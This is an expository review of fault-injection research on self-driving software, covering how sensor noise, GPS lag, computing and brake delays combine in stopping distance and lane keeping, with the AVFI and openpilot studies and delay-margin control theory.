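# Sensor noise and delay in self-driving software: how injected errors combine and what safety margins they imply

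## How sensing errors and delays reach the brakes and steering

Self-driving software steers, accelerates and brakes a car using measurements that always contain some error and are always out of date. A camera image shows the road as it was when the shutter closed, a satellite receiver's position may be off by several meters, and the brakes need time to build up force after a command. Engineers study how a running system responds to errors and delays by deliberately adding them, a method called fault injection. They repeat the test with larger and larger errors and plot driving performance against error size to get a degradation curve. They then use the curve to try to work out the safety margin, which is the distance, time or delay left before an error of a given size leads to a collision or a loss of control.

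A car that can stop in time with either a position error of one meter or an extra delay of two tenths of a second may not stop in time with both. If the two effects simply add, an engineer can set a safety margin for each separately. But if one makes the other worse, testing them separately understates the danger.

### The loop from sensors to wheels

The driving stack is the chain of software that handles sensing, localization, prediction, planning and control. *BRAUM* (Gan, Whatmough and colleagues) describes its usual layout using Autoware, a widely used open-source stack. Cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supply the data. Perception software detects and tracks objects. Localization software estimates the car's position on the map and the direction it points, using satellite fixes and inertial sensors that measure acceleration and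 rotation. Planning software uses both results to choose a path and issue the throttle, brake and steering commands. Each part consists of several smaller programs, called nodes, that pass messages to one another. The commands move the car, which changes what the sensors measure next, so the stack and the vehicle form a loop.

Errors in position and speed enter this loop at localization. A satellite receiver usually attaches an estimate of uncertainty to each position fix, and that estimate can be badly wrong. Kharwar (2026), in *FusionCore*, compared the fixes from a wheeled robot on a university campus with a more precise reference. The fixes carried a stated standard error of 3 m, but on one recording, from February 2012, half were more than 5.6 m off and one in a hundred was more than 234.9 m off. Fixes also arrive late. GPS lag, the age of a fix when the software uses it, is typically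 50–200 ms according to Kharwar, because the receiver needs that time to compute the fix and send it down a cable.

Computing delay builds up inside programs and in the messages between them. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, timed Autoware on a full-size car and found an average delay of 522 ms from perception to decision. Preparing the sensor data took 91 ms, localization 31 ms, perception 281 ms and planning 119 ms. Of the total, 369 ms (about 70 percent) was spent moving messages between programs. In the slowest one percent of cycles, the total exceeded 1,037 ms. These measurements come from one car and one software release, and they exclude the sensor's capture time and the brakes' response time. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that end-to-end latency,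 from sensor input to actuator output, does harm through its variation as well as its average size.

Brake delay comes next. *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) models the brakes as a first-order lag, in which the actual deceleration closes the gap to the commanded one at a rate proportional to the gap:

da/dt = (a_cmd − a)/τ

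After τ seconds the brakes deliver about 63 percent of the commanded deceleration, a_cmd. Integrating the equation over a full stop from speed v gives an added stopping distance of about vτ − a_cmd·τ²/2. For τ = 0.2 s, v = 25 m/s and a_cmd = 6 m/s², this is 4.9 m. A 0.2 s delay followed by full braking would add 5.0 m, so treating the lag as a pure delay of τ is a good approximation.

Communication delay affects only cars that rely on messages from other vehicles, remote computers or remote operators. It makes information about a neighboring car out of date or an operator's command late. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) describes a way to measure the delay in remote steering, using gyroscopes on the operator's and vehicle's steering wheels to record when each wheel starts to turn.

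Wherever a delay arises, its immediate effect is that the car carries out a command computed for an earlier state of the world. Weng and Yun (2026) quantify this mismatch in a paper on trading image detail against speed of response. After a delay of L seconds, a car at speed v has moved about vL, and a car turning at rate ω has rotated by about ωL. If the car is turning at 0.2 radians per second, its heading changes by about 5 degrees during a delay of 0.45 s.

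### Noise, bias, dropout, stale data and misalignment

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies camera, lidar and radar faults by origin as hardware, environmental, calibration, software or "synergistic", meaning that several causes interact. Its terms come from ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. A fault is an abnormal condition that may produce an error, which is a wrong value, and the error may produce a failure, in which some part of the car stops doing its job.

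The form of a sensing error or delay affects the downstream software more than its origin does. Five forms recur in the catalog and in most injection experiments.

Noise scatters readings around the true value, as when an aging lidar detector adds spurious points. Bias shifts every reading the same way, as when a radar antenna points slightly to one side and the radar places every object at the wrong angle. Averaging many readings reduces noise but does not reduce bias. Dropout is missing data, as when failing timing circuits lose frames or packets are lost on the way to the computer.

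Stale data look complete but describe an earlier moment. The same fault can cause stale data in one sensor and dropout in another. When Possenti and colleagues simulate a crashed sensor driver, the camera keeps repeating its last good image, while the lidar delivers an empty point cloud. A check for empty frames would therefore detect only the lidar crash.

Misalignment between sensors can be spatial, when vibration shifts one sensor relative to another, or temporal, when their timestamps do not match. Adding sensors protects against misalignment less than one might expect, because each sensor can still appear to work properly on its own.

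Possenti and colleagues also released a toolkit of 94 injection routines, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar, most with four levels of severity. Its timing fault delivers a frame that is one, two, four or eight frames old, a delay of 0.1 to 0.8 s for a camera or lidar running at 10 frames per second and 0.25 to 2.0 s for the slower radar. The toolkit does not cover satellite positioning or brakes. Its severity levels are not based on measurements of worn or damaged sensors, so Possenti and colleagues describe its results as "sensitivity evidence". An experiment with the toolkit can show that a detector performs worse under "severe" than under "moderate" misalignment, but not how often a car on the road will encounter either.

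The toolkit applies at most one fault to each frame, although its nine synergistic routines each combine two causes in a single fault. Sanghi (2026), an engineer of industrial autonomous vehicles, writes from experience in *Integration failures that only appear on real vehicles* that clock drift, vibration, heat and heavy data traffic occur together once the software runs on a real vehicle. He offers no measurements, but his observation suggests a limit on what a catalog of single faults can establish.

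### Where engineers insert the errors

Fault injection is older than self-driving cars. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes it as a well-established way to test computers and the machines they control, and adds a learning method that searches for the faults and situations most likely to lead to a safety violation. Studies differ in where they inject the faults.

An experimenter can corrupt the raw sensor data, as Possenti and colleagues do with images and point clouds. An experimenter can also alter the output of perception, for example by moving a detected car a meter to the left or deleting it, or intercept the messages between nodes. Lambertini, Pini and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting*, built a module that intercepts messages in a racing car's software. It renames the channels on which nodes publish,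 reads every message, and passes it on either unchanged or altered. The module can delay a message, add a constant offset or random noise, multiply a value, repeat an old value a set number of times, or stop publication. The other nodes run without any change to their code.

Weng and Yun delay the commands sent to the simulated car, which keeps applying the previous command for a chosen time after the software computes a new one. In cars that exchange messages, errors and delays can also enter through the network. Errors can also start in the computing hardware. *FaultGene* (2026) describes flipping individual bits in the registers of processors and graphics chips, along with late timestamps and shifted sensor mountings. In that setup, a frame that arrives too late for the perception software to accept counts as lost. A long enough injected delay therefore becomes dropout, and beyond that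 point a plot of performance against delay shows the effect of lost frames rather than late ones.

Where an error enters the software determines how many later stages can absorb it. Gan and colleagues made 14,196 injections into 23 Autoware nodes over 30 days and traced how many reached the actuator commands. None of the injections into the seven perception nodes did, compared with 23.4 percent of those into the node that locates the car by matching lidar data to a map. The share ranged from zero to 100 percent among the planning and control nodes and was highest for the decision-making node. The nodes' arithmetic partly explains these results. For example, localization multiplies speed by a very short time step to update the position, so a wrong speed causes only a small position error.

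The zero for perception may exclude errors that matter, because Gan and colleagues counted a node as corrupted only if its output lay outside the fault-free range by more than three times the mean value. A modest but lasting error in a pedestrian's position, for example, could stay below that threshold. They also caution that a corrupted command need not endanger anyone, because the loop will often correct a brief error in the next few cycles.

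Only a closed-loop test, in which the software's actions change what it senses next, can reveal such a correction. The alternative is to replay recorded data through the software. Replay is cheap and repeatable, but a late brake command doesn't affect the next frame, which shows the car wherever the original driver put it. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that replay tests cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that they test the software only in situations an expert driver got into, not in those its own driving would have created.

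Replay results can still help predict closed-loop performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared the published scores of eight driving systems on a benchmark built from recordings and on a closed-loop one. The overall scores ranked the systems in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical order. The collision score from the recordings was a much weaker predictor, at 0.45. The sample was small and none of the systems had injected faults, but the weak collision result matters because a study of delay most needs to predict collisions. Sanghi points out that a recording preserves one order of events, so a stack can look stable in replay and then brake late in its first week on a vehicle.

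Hardware-in-the-loop tests, which fall between simulation and road testing, connect real vehicle computers or sensors to a simulated world. *FaultGene* is one example. Some simulations are only partly closed-loop. In Lambertini and colleagues' racing simulator, the car responds to its own errors, but its opponents are "ghosts" that follow their course regardless of what the car does, and the software detects collisions from the logs afterwards.

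### How to read a degradation curve

The vertical axis of a degradation curve often shows the share of routes completed or the share of runs with a collision. *AVFI* (2019), an early injection tool, also reports traffic violations per kilometer and the time from the fault to the first violation. Studies of steering often use cross-track error, the sideways distance between the car and the path it should follow. Experimenters need to measure this distance from the car's true position in the simulator, as Lambertini and colleagues do, because a car with faulty localization may leave the track while its own estimate shows it on course.

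Weng and Yun had a camera-based neural network drive through two towns in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and delayed its commands by up to 200 ms. With delays of up to 100 ms, the network completed 92 to 100 percent of its routes, depending on the version. Around 150 ms, completions began to fall steeply and collisions rose sharply, a drop in performance that Weng and Yun call a "cliff". At 200 ms, the car completed between 0 and 8 percent of its routes and collided in 83 to 100 percent of runs.

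For a safety margin, the delay at which the completion rate starts to fall matters more than the average slope, but the data show only roughly where that is. Each version made twelve runs per setting, so a single run changes the completion rate by about 8 percentage points, and the measured delays are 50 ms apart. For delays of 100 ms and above, Weng and Yun also set the interval between decisions equal to the delay. At 200 ms, the car therefore acted on old commands and received only five new ones per second, compared with twenty in the undelayed runs. The sharp drop in completion rate reflects the combined effect of older commands and less frequent decisions.

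Delays in this range occur in practice. In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a driving system that takes 109.9 ms to reach each decision, about 10 ms longer than the interval between its decisions. They tested it in closed loop with delayed commands. Its delay falls between two of the points that Weng and Yun measured, 100 and 150 ms, so even if both systems reacted to delay in the same way, the curve would not show how close this system is to the delay at which performance drops sharply.

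During a 150 ms delay, a car travels 1.5 m at 10 m/s and 3.75 m at 25 m/s, so the delay at which performance drops sharply in town traffic does not carry over to a highway.

### A worked example: stopping at a line on the map

A single stop shows how the separate errors turn into meters. Weng and Yun give the standard formula for stopping distance,

d = v²/(2a) + vL

where v is the speed, a the deceleration and L the total delay. The first term is the distance covered while braking, and the second the distance covered before braking takes hold. Take a car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) that must stop at a line whose position it knows only from a map, with brakes that deliver 6 m/s². The delays below are round figures for illustration.

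| Contribution | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 4.17 s | 52.1 m |
| GPS lag | 0.10 s | 2.5 m |
| Computing delay | 0.15 s | 3.75 m |
| Brake delay | 0.20 s | 5.0 m |
| Total | 4.62 s | 63.3 m |

The delays add 11.25 m to the stopping distance. If the software didn't account for them and began to brake when it calculated that the line was 52.1 m away, the car would cross the line at 11.6 m/s, or about 42 km/h, and stop about 11 m past it. Its speed at the line would be this high because a braking car loses more speed per meter as it slows.

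Now suppose the software allows correctly for the full 0.45 s delay but measures the speed as 24 m/s, 1 m/s too low. It then calculates a stopping distance of 58.8 m instead of 63.3 m, about 4.5 m too short. Of this error, 4.1 m comes from the braking term and would be there even with no delay. The other 0.45 m comes from the speed error and the delay acting together, because the car travels 1 m/s faster than measured for 0.45 s. One meter of position error along the road reduces the stopping margin by one meter.

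The assumed computing delay of 0.15 s is optimistic. He and Shi timed a car that averaged 0.522 s, which would lengthen the stop by another 9.3 m, and a 99th-percentile cycle would lengthen it by another 22 m. Some of that time is spent detecting objects, which is not strictly necessary for stopping at a mapped line, but a planner that waits for the perception result before acting still incurs that delay.

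GPS lag appears in the table only because the line comes from a map. The software finds the distance to the line by subtracting the car's estimated position from the line's mapped position. If the estimate is 0.10 s old, it lies 2.5 m behind the car, and the line seems 2.5 m farther away than it is. GPS lag does not directly affect the distance to a stationary obstacle that the car's own lidar detects, because the lidar measures that distance itself. Even if the software then places the obstacle on the map using the wrong car position, the same error shifts both the car and the obstacle, so it cancels when the software subtracts their positions. The lidar's own delay still affects the distance. GPS lag can also do harm indirectly, for example if the software uses the map to decide which lane the obstacle is in, or if the position estimate jumps after the software records the obstacle but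 before it computes the distance.

The 2.5 m error is also avoidable. The filter that Kharwar describes stores the last second of inertial readings. When a late fix arrives, the filter goes back to its stored estimate from the time of the measurement, corrects it, and replays the inertial readings up to the present. If the speed used to bridge the 0.10 s is wrong by 1 m/s, the remaining error is 0.1 m. The method depends on accurate timestamps, so the clock drift that Sanghi describes would reintroduce part of the lag undetected.

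### Three ways errors combine

In the stopping example, the errors essentially add, which makes them easy to budget for. Delays and biases in the same direction add in full. Independent random errors partly cancel, so scatters of 3 m and 4 m combine to 5 m, the square root of the sum of their squares. The errors combine this simply because the car makes one decision and then carries it out.

Each steering correction responds to the result of earlier ones, so a delay can destabilize the feedback loop and make each late correction overshoot more than the last, as the lane-keeping experiments described later show. Two errors that are harmless separately may then be dangerous together, and adding their sizes in meters will not predict the danger. To detect this, an experimenter has to test each fault alone and then both at once. Lambertini and colleagues come close to this test in a simulated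 overtaking maneuver. With satellite and optical sensors dead and the inertial and lidar-based motion estimates 100 ms late, the racing car completed the pass and stopped safely. With the lidar-based estimate 500 ms late, it hit its opponent and left the track. The limit for a car that has already lost its satellite fixes is therefore somewhere between those two delays. Testing the same delays with the satellite receiver working would show whether losing the fixes lowered the limit.

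Noise and delay also combine because filtering out noise adds delay. The simplest filter averages the last N readings, which reduces the scatter by a factor of √N if their errors are independent. But the readings are from 0 to N − 1 sampling periods old, with a mean age of (N − 1)/2 periods, and for a steadily changing quantity the average equals the value at that mean age. Averaging nine readings at 20 Hz cuts the noise to a third but delays the signal by four periods of 0.05 s, or 0.2 s, as much as the brakes do in the stopping example.

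Whether the reduction in noise justifies the added delay depends on how fast the measured quantity changes. Averaging nine raw positions might reduce a scatter of 0.6 m to 0.2 m, but at 25 m/s the estimated position would be 5 m behind the car. Averaging speed causes no lag error while the car holds a constant speed. If the car accelerates at 3 m/s², the averaged speed is 0.6 m/s too low, which is dangerous because the software would underestimate the stopping distance. Better filters, including Kharwar's, use a model of the car's motion to carry earlier estimates forward before combining them with new readings, which removes most of the lag as long as the model is right.

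All along the chain, steps meant to reduce error also add delay. Gan and colleagues found that a low-pass filter near the end of Autoware, which smooths out sudden changes, reduced one injected error from 62.1 to 35.4 percent of the signal, but a filter of this type also slows a genuine command to brake hard. *Real-time loosely coupled GNSS and IMU integration via Factor Graph Optimization* (2026) examines a positioning method that deliberately waits for later satellite fixes before it gives its estimate for the present moment. The wait makes the output older and does not guarantee better accuracy, since a poor later fix can make the estimate worse. Filtering can also distort measurements of delay. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, the low-pass filter that cleans up the gyroscope signals shifts the moment at which each steering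 wheel appears to start turning, which adds error to the measured delay.

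## The first injection studies: AVFI and openpilot, 2018

Two small studies in 2018 were among the first to inject faults into a complete driving system and measure how the car behaved. One tested a neural network that drove a simulated car from camera images. The other tested openpilot, Comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance program, which already ran on several production cars. The injected faults caused many failures in both studies. The results are too coarse to set safety margins, but the gaps in the studies' designs show what a useful injection experiment needs.

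### AVFI: a camera-driven car in CARLA

A group at the University of Illinois presented *AVFI* at a workshop in 2018. The system it tested was a single neural network trained to imitate expert driving. The network took in images from one forward-facing camera on the hood and measurements such as the car's speed, and produced the driving commands directly. The CARLA simulator ran as a separate program that sent the images and applied the commands, so the injector could alter the images or the commands in transit.

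AVFI can inject four classes of fault. Data faults change sensor readings, and hardware faults flip bits or hold them at a fixed value. Timing faults delay, drop or reorder messages. Machine-learning faults add noise to the neural network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The published results cover only corrupted images and late commands, each tested separately, so they cannot show whether either fault worsens the effect of the other.

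The group corrupted the images in five ways, using Gaussian noise, scattered black and white pixels, a solid patch, a transparent patch and water drops. Overall, the car completed fewer of its missions in the allotted time and committed more traffic violations per kilometer. Both measures also varied more from run to run. *AVFI* plots these results without stating averages, so they show the direction of the changes but not their size. The violation count also combines crossing a lane line, driving on the curb and hitting a pedestrian.

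A later and larger test shows how much such results depend on the route. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, tested a better camera-based driver in 2,700 CARLA runs, 150 with clean images and 150 with each of 17 camera failures. With clean images the car collided four times. Strong blur, noise, condensation, a broken lens and an entirely black image were among the worst failures. Even with a black image, some runs on straight roads succeeded because the car drove straight ahead and nothing was in its way. Most collisions happened in turns. Some runs failed without a collision because the car stopped for another vehicle and never started moving again. A completion rate therefore means little without the mix of routes and a separate count of collisions.

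For the delay test, the Illinois group held back the network's commands by 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30 frames, which is 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1.33 or 2 s at the simulation's 15 frames per second. Violations per kilometer rose significantly. A car at 10 m/s travels 20 m in 2 s, and few drivers could steer through town with that much delay, though the paper calls it "a mere 2 s".

The bigger problem is that AVFI tested no delays between 0 and 0.33 s. The rise in violations between those two points is equally consistent with a driver that begins to fail at 0.05 s and one that copes until 0.3 s. Other systems have collapsed within that gap. The network that Weng and Yun tested had almost stopped completing routes at 0.2 s, and in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026), completions fell from 100 percent to below half between 0.15 and 0.225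 s.

Coarse steps remain a problem in newer work. Wang and colleagues delayed the commands of their 2026 driving system on 220 CARLA routes, three times over:

| Delay | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | 56.4% |
| 100 ms | 52.1% |
| 500 ms | 16.7% |
| 1,000 ms | 0.9% |

The starting figure is low because the routes were hard. Most of the loss occurs between 100 and 500 ms, but the test doesn't show where in that range. A straight line between those two points would put the delay that halves the success rate at about 370 ms. If performance drops sharply instead, the true figure could be anywhere between 100 and 500 ms. An engineer who needs a delay budget has to use a coarse sweep to find the range where performance falls steeply, then retest that range in small steps.

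### Openpilot: letting a hazard analysis choose the faults

Openpilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, while a human driver supervises. In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to choose when and where to inject faults, so that most runs would not go to faults that could do no harm. STPA starts from the accidents to be avoided and works back to the control actions that could cause them.

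The openpilot researchers began with three hazards: getting too close to the vehicle ahead, stopping for no reason, and leaving the lane. For each control action, they then identified the situations in which giving it, or failing to give it, would lead to one of these hazards. They described each situation by the time headway and the speed difference between the cars. Accelerating, for example, is dangerous when the headway is below about 2 to 3 s and the car is already closing on the one ahead. They used situations like this as triggers. During a run, the injector corrupted the data when one occurred and stopped when it had passed.

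The researchers injected faults into data from the radar, the camera and the car's speed and steering sensors. Radar faults included random errors in distance and speed, a vehicle that disappeared, a vehicle that did not exist, and a complete loss of data. For the camera, the researchers added rain, fog, snow or dirt to the images, changed their contrast, brightness or sharpness, or altered the lane positions reported by the vision software. Each of the five scenarios started with the car traveling at 60 mph behind a slower vehicle, and each was run 1,128 times.

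The trigger situation occurred and the fault became active in 3,678 of the 5,640 runs. Of these runs, 1,316 ended in a hazard, which is 35.8 percent of the runs with an active fault and 23 percent of all runs. Leaving the lane on an empty road counted as a hazard, so a hazard was not necessarily a crash.

Openpilot alerted the driver before 69.5 percent of the hazards and gave no alert for the other 402. The average time from the first alert to the hazard ranged from 2.71 to 6.08 s across scenarios, longer than the 1.8 s that Rubaiyat and colleagues took as a typical reaction time, but individual cases may have had much less warning. When radar or camera data vanished completely, openpilot warned the driver and stopped controlling the car instead of slowing it down. That may be acceptable with an attentive driver, but a car without one would need another way to stop safely.

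For comparison, Rubaiyat and colleagues injected the same faults at random times. The table gives the share of active faults that led to a hazard, for selected fault types.

| Fault | Chosen moment | Random moment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lane positions from the camera | 99.8% | 78.3% |
| Rain on the image | 92.9% | 67.5% |
| Fog, brightness or blur | 0% | 0.5% |
| Random errors in radar readings | 35.6% | 54.2% |
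| Vehicle ahead missing from radar | 8.3% | 32.5% |
| Nonexistent vehicle on radar | 21.9% | 14.2% |
| Wrong steering angle | 31.1% | 38.5% |
| Wrong camera distance to vehicle ahead | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong radar and camera distance together | 27.3% | 32.7% |

The last two rows come close to testing whether errors compound. A wrong camera distance alone never caused a hazard, and adding it to a wrong radar distance seems to have made little difference. For comparison, all radar-only faults together caused hazards in 28.9 percent of cases at chosen moments and 31.5 percent at random ones, though the comparison is loose because that group includes other kinds of fault. Rubaiyat and colleagues attribute the camera's small effect to openpilot relying mainly on radar for distance. That design also meant the camera could not correct a faulty radar.

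The radar results describe openpilot's real control code, but the image results should be treated more cautiously because openpilot's vision software was not open source. The researchers wrote a replacement that found lane markings with a small neural network, and fed it recorded road images shifted sideways to imitate the car's movement. The high hazard rate in rain and the near absence of hazards in fog therefore describe how the replacement behaved.

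Openpilot has also changed since. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) found that a newer version kept a larger distance in steady following, but in one of six scenarios it hit a vehicle that braked abruptly on a curve, with no fault injected. Without fault-free runs of the same scenario, an experimenter would have blamed such a crash on the injection.

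### Why the moment of injection matters

Across all fault types, 29.0 percent of the faults injected at random times led to a hazard, compared with 35.8 percent of those injected at chosen moments. Rubaiyat and colleagues took this as support for choosing the moment, but called for more experiments. The support is weaker than it looks because the triggers activated some fault types far more often than others. In particular, they rarely activated the nonexistent-vehicle fault, which caused few hazards. Weighting the hazard rates at chosen moments by the mix of faults in the random runs lowers 35.8 percent to about 31 percent, which removes most of the difference.

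The two groups of faults also differed in duration. Faults injected at chosen moments ended when the dangerous situation did, while randomly timed faults lasted until the end of the run. The extra time may be why several radar faults caused more harm when injected at random moments, but the experiment changed timing and duration together, so it cannot separate their effects.

Two later studies give stronger evidence that a fault's timing matters. In *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022) ran a newer openpilot in closed loop with CARLA and varied the faults' start time and duration separately. In the runs they plotted, faults that began outside a critical period caused no hazard, however long they lasted. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, 5,000 runs of random injection over several weeks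 produced no hazard. The learning method then selected 561 single faults in particular camera frames of drives by Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving stack. Of these, 460 (82 percent) caused a hazard, although faults of the same types had caused none in randomly chosen frames. Only 68 of 7,200 frames were dangerous.

The reason lies in a quantity that the paper calls the safety potential:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

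Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. The car is safe while δ is positive. An error that lengthens the stopping distance by 5 m is harmless when δ is 20 m but causes a collision when δ is 2 m. In one of the paper's examples, a car travelling at 33.5 m/s on a highway is accelerating when another vehicle moves into its lane and cuts δ from 20 m to 2 m. At that instant the injector raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and even full braking can no longer prevent the crash.

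Tests with random timing estimate how often a fault would do harm in the test traffic, so almost any system will look robust if that traffic is quiet. Tests with chosen timing are used to search for the smallest error that can cause a crash, which is closer to what a safety margin requires. The 82 percent is the success rate of that search, not the probability that a fault on the road will cause a collision.

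### Errors that never reach the wheels

An error is masked when the software absorbs it before it can affect the car. *Kayotee* (Jha, Tsai and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool for finding where this happens in a driving stack from the chipmaker Nvidia. The researchers could flip bits in the results of a graphics chip's calculations, corrupt the variables that one software module passes to the next, or change the final throttle, brake and steering commands. By injecting errors at each level in turn, they could see which layer absorbed them.

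No two closed-loop runs are exactly alike, so each run with an injected fault was compared with a set of fault-free runs. A value counted as wrong only if it fell outside the range seen in that set. If every monitored value stayed within the range, the fault was masked. Otherwise, the fault either crashed or froze the software or silently corrupted data. Silent corruption could change the driving commands and, in the worst case, leave the car too little room to stop.

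The Kayotee paper included no measurements because of Nvidia's restrictions, but its successor, *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, reported some. Of 2,400 bit-flip injections into the graphics chips running Nvidia's software, 1.9 percent changed the commands to the car, and none of those created a hazard. The software crashed or froze in 7.35 percent of the injections, and the researchers assumed that a backup system would handle those failures.

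The researchers gave three reasons for the masking. The software recomputes its outputs many times a second, so a brief error has little time to spread before new data replace it. Filters and controllers smooth out sudden changes. And in many situations the car has enough room that a wrong command does not matter. The car can also compensate for an error. When the researchers corrupted the throttle for 30 frames in a row, the software detected the extra speed and braked.

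All of this works best against brief errors. A camera that is always 0.2 s late or mounted slightly askew has the same fault in every frame, so new data don't correct it. Random errors that lasted 10 to 100 frames came closer to causing harm than brief ones, increasing Apollo's largest distance from the lane center from 0.34 m to 0.7 m, just short of the 0.8 m that counted as a hazard. A low rate of harm from bit flips is therefore no evidence that a car will tolerate a steady delay or a misaligned sensor.

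### Do simple test drivers mislead?

Jha and colleagues criticized both 2018 studies for testing "overly simplistic" systems with few sensors that do not represent production self-driving software. The criticism fits AVFI's image tests well, because the car had only one camera and one network. It could not check a corrupted image against a second sensor, and it had no separate tracker to keep a record of a pedestrian who vanished for a frame. Its failure rates under noise or water drops therefore cannot be assumed to apply to a car with radar, lidar and several cameras.

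This objection is weaker against AVFI's delay test, because the delay came after the network had made its decision, when extra sensors can no longer help. Wang and colleagues' far more capable system, which uses six cameras, still failed on almost every route with a one-second delay.

*FaultGene* makes a more direct comparison, using real vehicle-type computers connected to CARLA. Its tests randomly dropped camera frames from a modular stack and from a simple network that steers from a single camera. On sharp turns with 10 percent of frames missing, the modular stack succeeded in 88.8 percent of runs and the simple network in 84.6 percent. The maneuver made a larger difference than the design, since at the same drop rate the modular stack succeeded in 94.2 percent of runs when following a vehicle but only 54.6 percent when overtaking. Two systems are too few for a general rule, but here the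 simple network was a fair guide to how the modular stack handles sharp turns with missing frames.

When applied to openpilot, the criticism confuses whether the software was realistic with whether the results apply to self-driving software. The control software was a real product, and its dependence on radar was a real weakness of cars on the road at the time. But it was built to assist a driver, so its hazard rates are weak evidence about software designed to drive alone. The least realistic part of the experiment was the substitute vision module. Later researchers have turned to fuller stacks. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), for example, searches for sensor faults on Apollo. As Kayotee illustrates, a company that owns production software may not allow anyone to publish the results.

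## Late camera images and late steering commands in lane keeping

Lane keeping is a good task for measuring how much delay steering can tolerate, because the car does little except control its position across the lane, and control theory provides a prediction to compare with the measurements. Two simulation studies from 2026 tested delays below 0.33 s, which AVFI had not covered, in steps of 50 to 75 ms.

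### Why a late correction overshoots

Turning the steering wheel changes a car's heading, and the car then moves sideways gradually as it drives forward. A car that has drifted left of its lane's center must steer right to head back, then steer left to straighten up before it reaches the center. With a delay, the software is still responding to the car's old position on the left when the car reaches the center, so the car crosses the center pointing right. The correction for that error also comes late, and if the delay is long enough, each swing is wider than the one before.

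*PLM-Net* (Khalil and Kwon, 2024) illustrates the effect of delay with two cars at the same low speed, one steering from current images and the other from old ones. On a straight road, the correct steering angle stays at zero, so the cars drive identically and tests there reveal little about delay. At the first curve, the car with old images continues straight. It then zigzags even after the road straightens, because each wrong action changes the images that determine the next one.

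### The delay margin

Control engineers estimate the tolerable delay from how the steering loop responds when the car sways from side to side at different frequencies. The loop's correction is larger than the error when the swaying is slow and smaller when it is fast, and the two are equal at the crossover frequency. If the correction at this frequency arrives half a cycle late, it pushes the car the way it is already going, and the swaying never dies out. The phase margin is the additional lag, expressed as an angle, that the loop can take before this happens.

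A delay of τ seconds leaves the size of a correction unchanged but adds a lag of ωτ radians at frequency ω. Setting this lag equal to the phase margin gives the longest delay the loop can take, which engineers call the delay margin:

delay margin = phase margin / crossover frequency

A common recommendation, found in O'Reilly's *Process Control*, is a phase margin of at least 60°, or 1.05 radians. At a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second, a 60° phase margin gives a delay margin of 1.05/3, or about 0.35 s.

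With a delay of 0.35 s the car would sway forever, so a comfortable limit is well below that. A delay of 0.2 s already removes 34° of the 60° phase margin. With the remaining 26°, the car would sway several times after each disturbance, taking roughly two seconds per swing.

A controller that makes strong steering corrections to follow the lane center closely will usually tolerate less delay than a sluggish one. In an exercise from the course notes *Delay and delay margin*, a loop with a phase margin of 100° and a crossover frequency of 0.5 radians per second tolerates 3.49 s of delay. Making the controller respond ten times as strongly raises the crossover frequency to about 5 radians per second and lowers the phase margin to about 85°, which cuts the tolerable delay to 0.296 s.

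According to the notes, in a linear loop, where doubling an error doubles the response, all the delays act like one delay equal to their sum. A late image should therefore do as much harm as an equally late command. Real steering is only approximately linear, since the wheels can turn only so far and so fast, and vision software may lose the lane altogether.

### Speed multiplied by delay

Ji, Avedisov and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of latency on teleoperated driving maneuvers*, derived a rule for how the tolerable delay changes with speed. The researchers, from the University of Michigan and Toyota, modeled a car as a bicycle whose wheels do not slip:

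dy/dt = v sin ψ

dψ/dt = (v/l) tan γ(t − τ)

Here y is the sideways distance from a straight path, ψ the heading relative to the path, v the speed, l the wheelbase (the distance between the axles), γ the steering angle and τ the total delay. The controller steers to reduce both y and ψ by setting tan γ = −k_ψψ − k_y y, where the gains k_ψ and k_y determine how strongly it responds to heading and position.

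Speed multiplies the right side of both equations. Without a delay, a car going twice as fast would follow the same path in half the time. Only the delay does not shrink with the time, so Ji and colleagues could combine speed and delay into one number, the scaled delay vτ/l. In their example, a car with a wheelbase of 2.73 m follows the same path at 2.73 m/s with a delay of 0.4 s as at 5.46 m/s with a delay of 0.2 s. In both cases, it travels 1.09 m before a correction takes effect.

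Ji and colleagues also calculated which gains return the car to its path fastest for a given scaled delay. Doubling the scaled delay halves the best gain on heading and cuts the best gain on position to a quarter. A controller with these gains stays stable until the scaled delay reaches about 2.5 times the value it was designed for. With gains chosen for a scaled delay of 0.4, the simulated car oscillated strongly when the scaled delay was 1.0 and diverged from the path when it was 1.4.

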